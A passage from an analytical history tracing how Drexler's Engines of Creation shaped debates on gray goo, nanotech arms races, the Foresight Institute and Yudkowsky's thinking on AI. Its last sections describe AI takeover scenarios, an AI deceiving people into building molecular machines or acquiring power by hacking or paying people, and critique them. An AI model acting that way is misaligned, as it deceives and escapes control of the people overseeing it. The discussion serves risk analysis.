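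Drexler recommends a mixed strategy. He argues that the democracies, which already led in software and biotechnology, should keep a lead large enough that they would not panic and cut corners. They should use the time to build shields, through institutions as open as the work allowed. They should also invite Soviet participation and avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory.

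This last condition is hard to reconcile with chapter 11. A government that expects a rival to prevent it from ever catching up has reason to feel threatened, even if the rival's institutions are open. If the democracies did let others catch up, the shield would face the open arms race whose outcome Drexler said he could not predict.

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, criticized this part of the plan in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper that also contains one of the first uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He doubted that anyone would get a decisive lead. Several countries were developing the underlying science at once, and even a few years' lead would be very expensive. A country that did get ahead would have to decide quickly whether to impose its will on the others, and he thought democratic leaders would be reluctant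 to attack a large nuclear power that had not provoked them. He thought it more likely that several rivals would have assemblers at about the same time.

Gubrud argued that such rivals could not keep a stable peace. If factories double in number about every fifteen minutes, a country falls behind by a factor of two with each doubling it misses, so one that starts two hours late faces a rival 256 times as strong. No country could safely wait to find out whether a neighbour had really begun to arm. Once both sides had filled the sea and near-Earth space with small weapons, their forces would lie side by side. A surprise attack everywhere at once would then favour the attacker, and the advantage would grow as the distances between the forces shrank. He thought fully automated factories run by AI would create the same problem without assemblers, though more slowly.

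Drexler came to take such a race seriously too. In the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later book that he co-wrote, Japan leads, Europe and America chase it, and strategists who play through the possible wars "come away shaken". (The Foresight Institute is the organisation that Drexler co-founded in 1986 to prepare people for nanotechnology.)

Gubrud wanted nations to build a common security system, which he described as in effect a single global regime, with local laws left to each nation. That is at least as hard to arrange as Drexler's benevolent lead. Gubrud also made a smaller, more useful proposal. He argued that countries could let one another monitor their territory for the mass production of weapons, which needs materials and energy on a scale that is difficult to hide. This partly answers Drexler's point that inspectors cannot find microscopic machines,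 because they need not find each one to detect mass production, but it would not catch somebody making a single dangerous replicator.

### Joy's essay and Freitas's arithmetic

Most of the public learned of these ideas from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired essay, Joy (2000) recalled that *Engines of Creation* had calmed him in the 1980s because it led him to expect that progress would solve most problems without him. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon, if at all. In 1999 he heard that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, went back to the book, and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers.

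Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because they need no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone might let a small group cause enormous destruction. He called gray goo a depressing end to the human adventure that "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". His words have sometimes been mistaken for Drexler's. A paper by Robert Freitas, discussed below, places them directly after the passage from *Engines of Creation* without indicating that someone else wrote them. Drexler had said only that people could not risk certain accidents, and then explained why he thought they were preventable.

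Joy found Drexler's safeguards naive. An active shield, he wrote, could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world it was supposed to protect. The objection is serious because the shield would have to be everywhere, act faster than people can, and identify and destroy threats automatically, so a fault in how it identified them would also be everywhere. Tests in space would find some faults but could not include every organism on Earth. Even a shield without faults would amount to a permanent armed force covering the planet, and whoever decided what counted as a threat would have much of the power that Drexler feared in the hands of a state. A later Foresight text, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, calls for "multipolar" shields, held by many parties instead of one.

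Joy instead proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. The example is unfortunate, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and went on secretly developing such weapons on a huge scale, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Joy accepted that verification would be difficult, and asked for inspections on an unprecedented scale and for scientists willing to report their colleagues.

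John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied, in a chapter of *The Invisible Future*, that Joy saw the technology clearly but left out how societies respond to it. Freitas and Ralph Merkle objected in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a ban would fail, and would mostly stop the responsible people who might have built defences. They also quote Joy in late 2003 saying that people should do what they could "to give the good guys a head start", which is quite close to Drexler's idea of a leading force.

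Within weeks of Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) became the first in this argument to work out how fast gray goo could spread, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem. Freitas found that ordinary rock would make poor food because it has little carbon and hardly any usable energy, whereas living matter is about 23% carbon by weight and is also fuel. The danger is therefore to life on the surface, not to the whole planet as in popular versions.

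He put the smallest plausible replicator at about 70 million atoms and assumed it could copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times as fast as the one in *Engines of Creation*. If nothing else slowed it down, its descendants could consume all 5×10¹⁵ kilograms of life on Earth in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would take more than three weeks to reach the far side of the world, though more starting points would shorten that.

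Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator would release about 100 million joules, so converting the whole living world would release 5×10²³ joules. Released over two hours, that heat would average nearly four hundred times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, and living matter would boil or burn before the replicators could use it. Released over twenty months, it would average about 10¹⁶ watts, or some 6% of the power of that sunlight. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating 6% more power requires a temperature about 1.4% higher, a warming of roughly 4°C.

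Exponential growth would therefore stop early. If the planet's average temperature could rise no higher than 27°C, replicators would reach the heat limit when they made up only 0.001% of the mass of living things, and the last seventeen doublings would take about seven months. Freitas concluded that fast replicators could be detected by their heat and that slower ones would leave time to respond.

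The calculation depends heavily on how much heat replication is assumed to release. Freitas notes that if builders found a process that released a thousandth as much, the final doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the water, though he knew of no design that could do it. Replicators that worked slowly enough could not be detected by their heat. To catch those, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* considers inspecting every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year, or 10¹⁹ cells a second, which only a worldwide system of tiny machines could do. Twenty months is ample warning only if a defence already exists, so the reassuring conclusion assumes something very like Drexler's active shield.

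According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy answered that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. The novelist John Robert Marlow also objected to active shields, calling them "seemingly suicidal" on the site Nanotechnology Now (2004). He offered an alternative but admitted that it was also insane in its own way.

### The alarm of 2003 and what Drexler withdrew

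Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny machines hunt people, brought the fear to a mass audience. Early in 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials. That spring British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about gray goo. In The Spectator, the science journalist Roger Highfield blamed the prince's worry on the influence of the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, whose own worry he traced to Crichton. The prince wrote in 2004 that he had never believed tiny robots would devour the planet.

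The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible. It advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems, above all the possible toxicity of very small manufactured particles. The alarm about gray goo had helped draw attention to this hazard, though the two were almost unrelated. By the time the report appeared, governments in Europe and North America had reluctantly conceded that existing safety rules might not be adequate for such materials, according to ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004).

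In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal Nanotechnology. They argued that desktop factories of the kind described in *Nanosystems* made free-living replicators unnecessary. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compared a part removed from such a factory to a light bulb out of its socket, because both would be inert. A free-living replicator would need to carry its own shell, computer, blueprints and chemical plant, and to digest whatever it met. University of Toronto Magazine reported their point that a dandelion and a lion are chemically very different as food. All that extra engineering would produce a machine that made things less efficiently, so nobody would do it.

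Rincon (2004), in *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*, told BBC readers that Drexler had backed away from his famous claim, but Drexler withdrew less than the headline suggests. He no longer thought that industry would use free-living replicators, so their accidental escape was no longer a likely by-product of manufacturing. He still held that physical law allows such machines and that somebody could build one on purpose. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for Times Higher Education, said that if he could go back twenty years he would still describe the risks, but under a less catchy name, and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished that he had started describing desktop factories sooner, which are no more mobile than a printer.

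Drexler now thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful manufacturing while competing for wealth and military advantage. His safer design, the desktop factory, does not reduce that danger, because the arms race Gubrud described requires only factories that can build more factories, and desktop factories can do that.

Phoenix and Drexler also wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator, as Freitas had in 2000, when he proposed a moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves. In 1986 Drexler had thought a ban on assemblers almost impossible to negotiate, because countries would also have to give up so much of value. They would give up very little by banning only free-living replicators, if factories do the work better. But inspection would be no easier than before, since a factory able to make almost anything could presumably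 make a forbidden replicator, and one replicator would be far too small to find.

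## How the book reached the Foresight Institute, the Extropians and Yudkowsky

Drexler set up the Foresight Institute in California with Christine Peterson and James Bennett rather than wait for governments to discover these plans. Its purpose was to promote the technology and prepare people for its dangers. The institute also took up two proposals from chapters 13 and 14 about how a society could judge technical claims, such as whether an active shield would work.

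### Fact forums and hypertext

In chapter 13, Drexler adapts the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s. In his version, which he calls a fact forum, each side first ranks the factual claims it considers most important. The two sides then argue and cross-examine each other about the top-ranked claims, while a referee looks for wording that both will accept. Where they cannot agree, a technical panel writes an opinion on what is known and what remains uncertain. The forum then publishes the agreed statements, the arguments and the panel's opinions, and leaves policy to others.

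Drexler's exchange with Smalley might have gone better under these rules. Once Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, a referee could have ended the argument about fingers and asked the panel which reactions work without water. But both sides must first agree to discuss facts separately from policy, and a side that expects to lose on the facts has a reason to refuse. In the late 1970s, Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers and power companies fighting over a high-voltage line, but they could not agree on its terms and it never met.

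Chapter 14 proposes publishing through hypertext, or linked documents on a computer network. A reader of a printed article may never learn that another journal published a refutation six months later. Drexler's system would link criticism to the claim it addresses, and replies to the criticism. Readers would also have more reason to trust a claim that many critics had seen and none had undermined.

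A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* points out that hardly anyone else in 1986 expected a worldwide hypertext system within ten years. The World Wide Web arrived in that time, but its links run in only one direction, so a page doesn't show who has criticised it. In 1995 Drexler called for someone to add this missing feature. The Foresight Institute tried this on its own documents with a program called Crit, which let readers attach comments to particular lines of a web page, but most websites never adopted anything like it.

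### Prizes, guidelines and grants

Foresight held its first research conference in Palo Alto in October 1989, for protein designers, chemists and people who moved atoms with microscopes. It also awards the Feynman Prizes for progress towards building with atomic precision. The first went in 1993 to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student who had modelled a tool for removing single hydrogen atoms. Nadrian Seeman won in 1995 for building cubes and other shapes out of DNA, and Fraser Stoddart won in 2007, nine years before he shared a Nobel Prize for molecular machines. Foresight also offers a separate prize of $250,000 for building both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device. Nobody had won it by 2017, the last year covered in the institute's own history.

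In February 1999 the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Monterey to write safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The central rule of the version it released in June 2000 is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Some of the safeguards, including dependence on an artificial "vitamin", come from the 1986 book, and others go further. Designers could make a replicator depend on instructions broadcast from outside, so that it would stop when the signal stopped. They could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it, which would prevent the replicator from evolving. Bill Joy, who had just called for giving up the technology, joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

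The guidelines were voluntary and were modeled on the US National Institutes of Health's rules for genetic engineering from the 1970s. Those rules applied to experiments that biologists were already doing, often with NIH funding, whereas in 2000 nobody had built a replicator. The participants declined to endorse a treaty. They argued that a ban obeyed by 99.99% of people would leave the technology to the other 0.01%, though those people would presumably ignore voluntary guidelines too.

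Neil Jacobstein revised the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* over several years. In the 2006 version, he adopted Drexler and Phoenix's argument that manufacturers would lose little by doing without free-living replicators (Jacobstein, 2006). He accepted that determined terrorists might still build some, with considerable difficulty, and wanted an "immune system" ready in case they did.

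The institute's interest in AI goes back to the book, but it became more practical from 2017, when Foresight began annual workshops on how companies and great powers might coordinate over artificial general intelligence. By 2026 it was running offices for AI researchers in San Francisco and Berlin. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes a call for proposals that closed on 31 October 2026. It offered grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, for work on computing hardware owned by individuals and communities, ways for people and AI systems to cooperate, and science done mainly by AI. An earlier round that year was part of a programme worth about $3 million annually, according to fundsforNGOs, which is far less than AI companies spend.

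The October call includes automated nanotechnology, the pairing of AI and molecular machines described in chapter 5 of the book. The institute is therefore still trying to speed up the development Drexler forecast while also funding protection against it.

### The Extropians

Many of the book's keenest readers were Extropians, members of a movement that grew up around the magazine *Extropy*. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine in California in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. Max More used "extropy", as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), suggests that the institute's email list may have mattered more than its conferences. In the 1990s, many people first encountered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology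 to overcome human limits such as ageing, on that list.

*Engines of Creation* gave the Extropians a physical mechanism for much of what they wanted, including almost free goods and an end to ageing. It also gave them a reason to try cryonics in the meantime. Most Extropians at the time were also libertarians who preferred "spontaneous order", which arises when people deal freely with one another, to central planning. They could find support for this in Drexler's account of progress as variation and selection. Chapter 12 fit their politics less well, because it relies on a group of governments to get assemblers first and keep its lead.

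The list archive preserves some of the members' views on the dangers. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenage subscriber, wrote to someone Fortune magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. His message, headed *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, did not mention any danger. He complained that the other Extropians had talked about contacting this person and done nothing. He thought nanotechnology less important than raising intelligence, and predicted that human history would end in under thirty years, after computers became able to improve themselves.

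Two years later Yudkowsky told the list that he wanted to build AI quickly, mainly "to beat the nanotechnologists", before gray goo killed everyone. Billy Brown replied that even a specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. He also distrusted the idea of building one superintelligent AI to protect everybody. Reflecting the Extropian suspicion of central control, he thought a community of near-equals who could restrain one another would be safer than any single being with unlimited power. Yudkowsky had no good answer to this objection until 2001.

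### A deadline for building AI

Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979, later became one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI. In his essay *Raised in Technophilia* (September 2008), he names Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* as a major childhood influence. Pournelle was a science writer and novelist who argued against the environmental pessimism of the 1970s. Yudkowsky read the book at nine, and it taught him to liken critics of technology to the people who had once opposed vaccination.

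Yudkowsky encountered nanotechnology soon afterwards. He wrote around 2000 that he had lived with the prospect "since age eleven", but did not say that he found it in Drexler's book. In a much later forum discussion, a commenter whom others addressed as Eliezer wanted an introduction for people who had not grown up reading *Engines of Creation* at twelve. He very likely read the book as a child, but he may not have got his ideas about AI from it, since I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge had also written about machines that improve machines.

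By Yudkowsky's account, he first began to doubt his optimism in 1997 or 1998, during a debate on whether defence against nanotechnology would be easy. Some of his fellow enthusiasts imagined unbreakable walls of diamond. He answered that diamond cannot withstand a nuclear weapon, and that programmers had failed to secure computer networks even though they could control every bit in them. While arguing, he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life on Earth might be at risk. He already planned to build AI as fast as possible. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he kept the plan but had a new reason to hurry, because he wanted to finish before nanotechnology arrived.

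Yudkowsky's fear changed during 1999, according to the list archive. In *Major Technologies*, a message of 5 January, Yudkowsky (1999) expected researchers at Foresight or the company Zyvex to release their results naively, after which somebody would turn the Earth to gray goo. A few hours later he called active shields "a pipe dream". He wrote that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would lose every time to replicators designed as weapons, and that the only halfway sane analysis he had seen was Mark Gubrud's. By 27 November, when he had been reading about the two world wars, he was "not worried about grey goo" at all, because he thought any competent designer could prevent it. He now feared "nanowar", because he thought nations at war use every weapon they have. Drexler's public emphasis also moved from accident to deliberate use, but only in 2004.

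Yudkowsky (1999) responded to this fear with a schedule in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he continued revising in 2000. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. He estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's forecast of 2015, which Wired had reported in 1995, and moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier after recent breakthroughs. He put AI at about 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. He thought a determined effort could bring AI forward far enough, but not mind copying, so he set a target for AI of 2010, and preferably 2005.

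Yudkowsky planned to build a seed AI, a program that could raise its own intelligence by redesigning itself. He considered EURISKO the best existing example, though its author took most of the credit for its victories. He hoped to become "the Drexler of transhuman AI". In case nanotechnology came first, he borrowed design-ahead, Drexler's term for designing devices before anyone has the tools to make them. People could plan survival stations in space and an AI that used the enormous computing power of molecular computers to make up for its crude design.

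*The Plan to Singularity* made sense if its forecasts were right and AI was safe, but it treated AI almost entirely as a rescue. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could not "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity it got. He also thought engineers should decide the AI's goals, rather than a board, a government or a public vote. Drexler had wanted technical panels to settle the facts and leave policy to others, whereas Yudkowsky would have let the engineers settle both.

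### How Yudkowsky came to reject the hurry

Foresight's news site, Nanodot, opened in May 2000, and its first post announced a new version of Yudkowsky's design for a self-improving AI. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that July. A year later the institute had guidelines for making AI friendly, as Foresight had for nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the book-length argument behind them, carried an endorsement from Drexler, who wrote that the institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

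Yudkowsky still wanted AI before nanotechnology, but now only if the AI was friendly. He argued that a safe AI would help people handle nanotechnology, by working on defences and refusing to design weapons, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. He also saw a danger in delay, because faster computers would let less skilled people build an AI without making it easier to give one good goals.

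He also answered people like Brown who preferred many powers to one, by considering a world in which many superintelligent AIs each control their own territory. If attack is easier than defence, sooner or later one of them will attack and destroy the rest. If defence is easier, nobody can rescue the people who live under a cruel one. He therefore thought a friendly AI would probably become a single "Sysop", or system operator, which would enforce a few rules throughout the solar system and otherwise leave people alone. This resembles an active shield that makes its own decisions, and it has the same weakness, since a fault in its goals would affect everybody at once.

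In a footnote, *Creating Friendly AI* credits *Engines of Creation* with raising the problem that beings able to copy themselves very fast could divide any fixed stock of resources until everyone was poor. Yudkowsky suggested giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system's matter. Anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough of it to live on.

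In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky neglected politics. He pointed out that Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable and relied on the most advanced projects to make their AI friendly. Drexler's chapters on institutions had at least assumed that developers would need outside pressure.

In other essays from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that hurrying had seemed safe because he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. In the early 2000s he came to think that intelligence can serve any goal, and that a powerful AI with the wrong one would kill everyone as surely as a war would. On that view, racing to build AI before nanotechnology makes sense only if the AI is less likely to be fatal. If nanotechnology has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a rushed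 AI has an 80% chance, winning the race makes things worse. The 2010 deadline also proved wrong, since no one had built an assembler by then.

### Nanotechnology as a tool for AI

Yudkowsky kept nanotechnology in his arguments but gave it a different role. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he presented it as something a superintelligence might invent and use. He argued that an AI that thinks millions of times faster than people would still have to act through slow human hands and factories, unless it could build faster tools. Molecular nanotechnology was his main example of such tools. An AI that had it would not need robot armies or blackmail, and could rearrange the world before people had time to respond.

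Yudkowsky's 2022 "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" uses the same example. An AI gets people to make its first molecular machines without their understanding what the machines are for, and those machines build tougher ones. Drexler proposed the same sequence from protein to harder materials in 1986, with human engineers in place of the AI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, explains why they expect such machines to be possible. Like Drexler, it argues from the molecular machines in living cells, such as ribosomes. It also cites algae, which are in effect solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day.

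The supplement is most useful on why evolution might have left better machines unbuilt, a question Drexler answered only briefly. If an improvement needs five new genes at once, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so selection can hardly favour the combination. Weak materials are also better suited to evolution. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, so a small mutation can change the shape slightly and sometimes improve it. A tightly bonded structure would offer fewer useful variations.

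This answers anyone who thinks that life has already found the best molecular machines, but it doesn't address Richard Jones's objection about rigid parts in warm, wet conditions or show how to get from protein to diamond. In 2023 the physicist and blogger titotal reviewed the research in "'Diamondoid bacteria' nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?" and found mostly calculations, with a few experiments that were far from producing a working machine. The Ottawa group has since placed carbon atoms reliably, but nobody has built a machine this way, let alone one that copies itself outdoors, so titotal's main objection stands.

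In a 2007 essay, *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky had argued that a prediction can be rational before anyone has tested it, if it follows from tested physics. That is fair for the claim that such machines are possible, but it doesn't settle how soon an AI could build them, which depends on how many experiments the AI would need. According to the online supplement, an AI would have to run some, but they would probably slow a superintelligence very little.

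Others reply that the argument doesn't need nanotechnology. In the discussion under *For FAI*, a forum post asking whether nanotechnology was the best example to use, one commenter said that it was only one of a dozen technologies that might give an AI a decisive advantage, so at least one would probably work. If each of twelve technologies had an independent one-in-five chance of working, there would be a 93% chance that at least one did. But the chances are not independent, because most new technologies would depend on the same doubtful assumption, that very fast thinking can replace years of laboratory work. The reply is stronger for methods that need no new science, such as breaking into computers or paying people to do things, but these methods would give an AI's opponents more time to notice and respond than the sudden attack in Yudkowsky's example.
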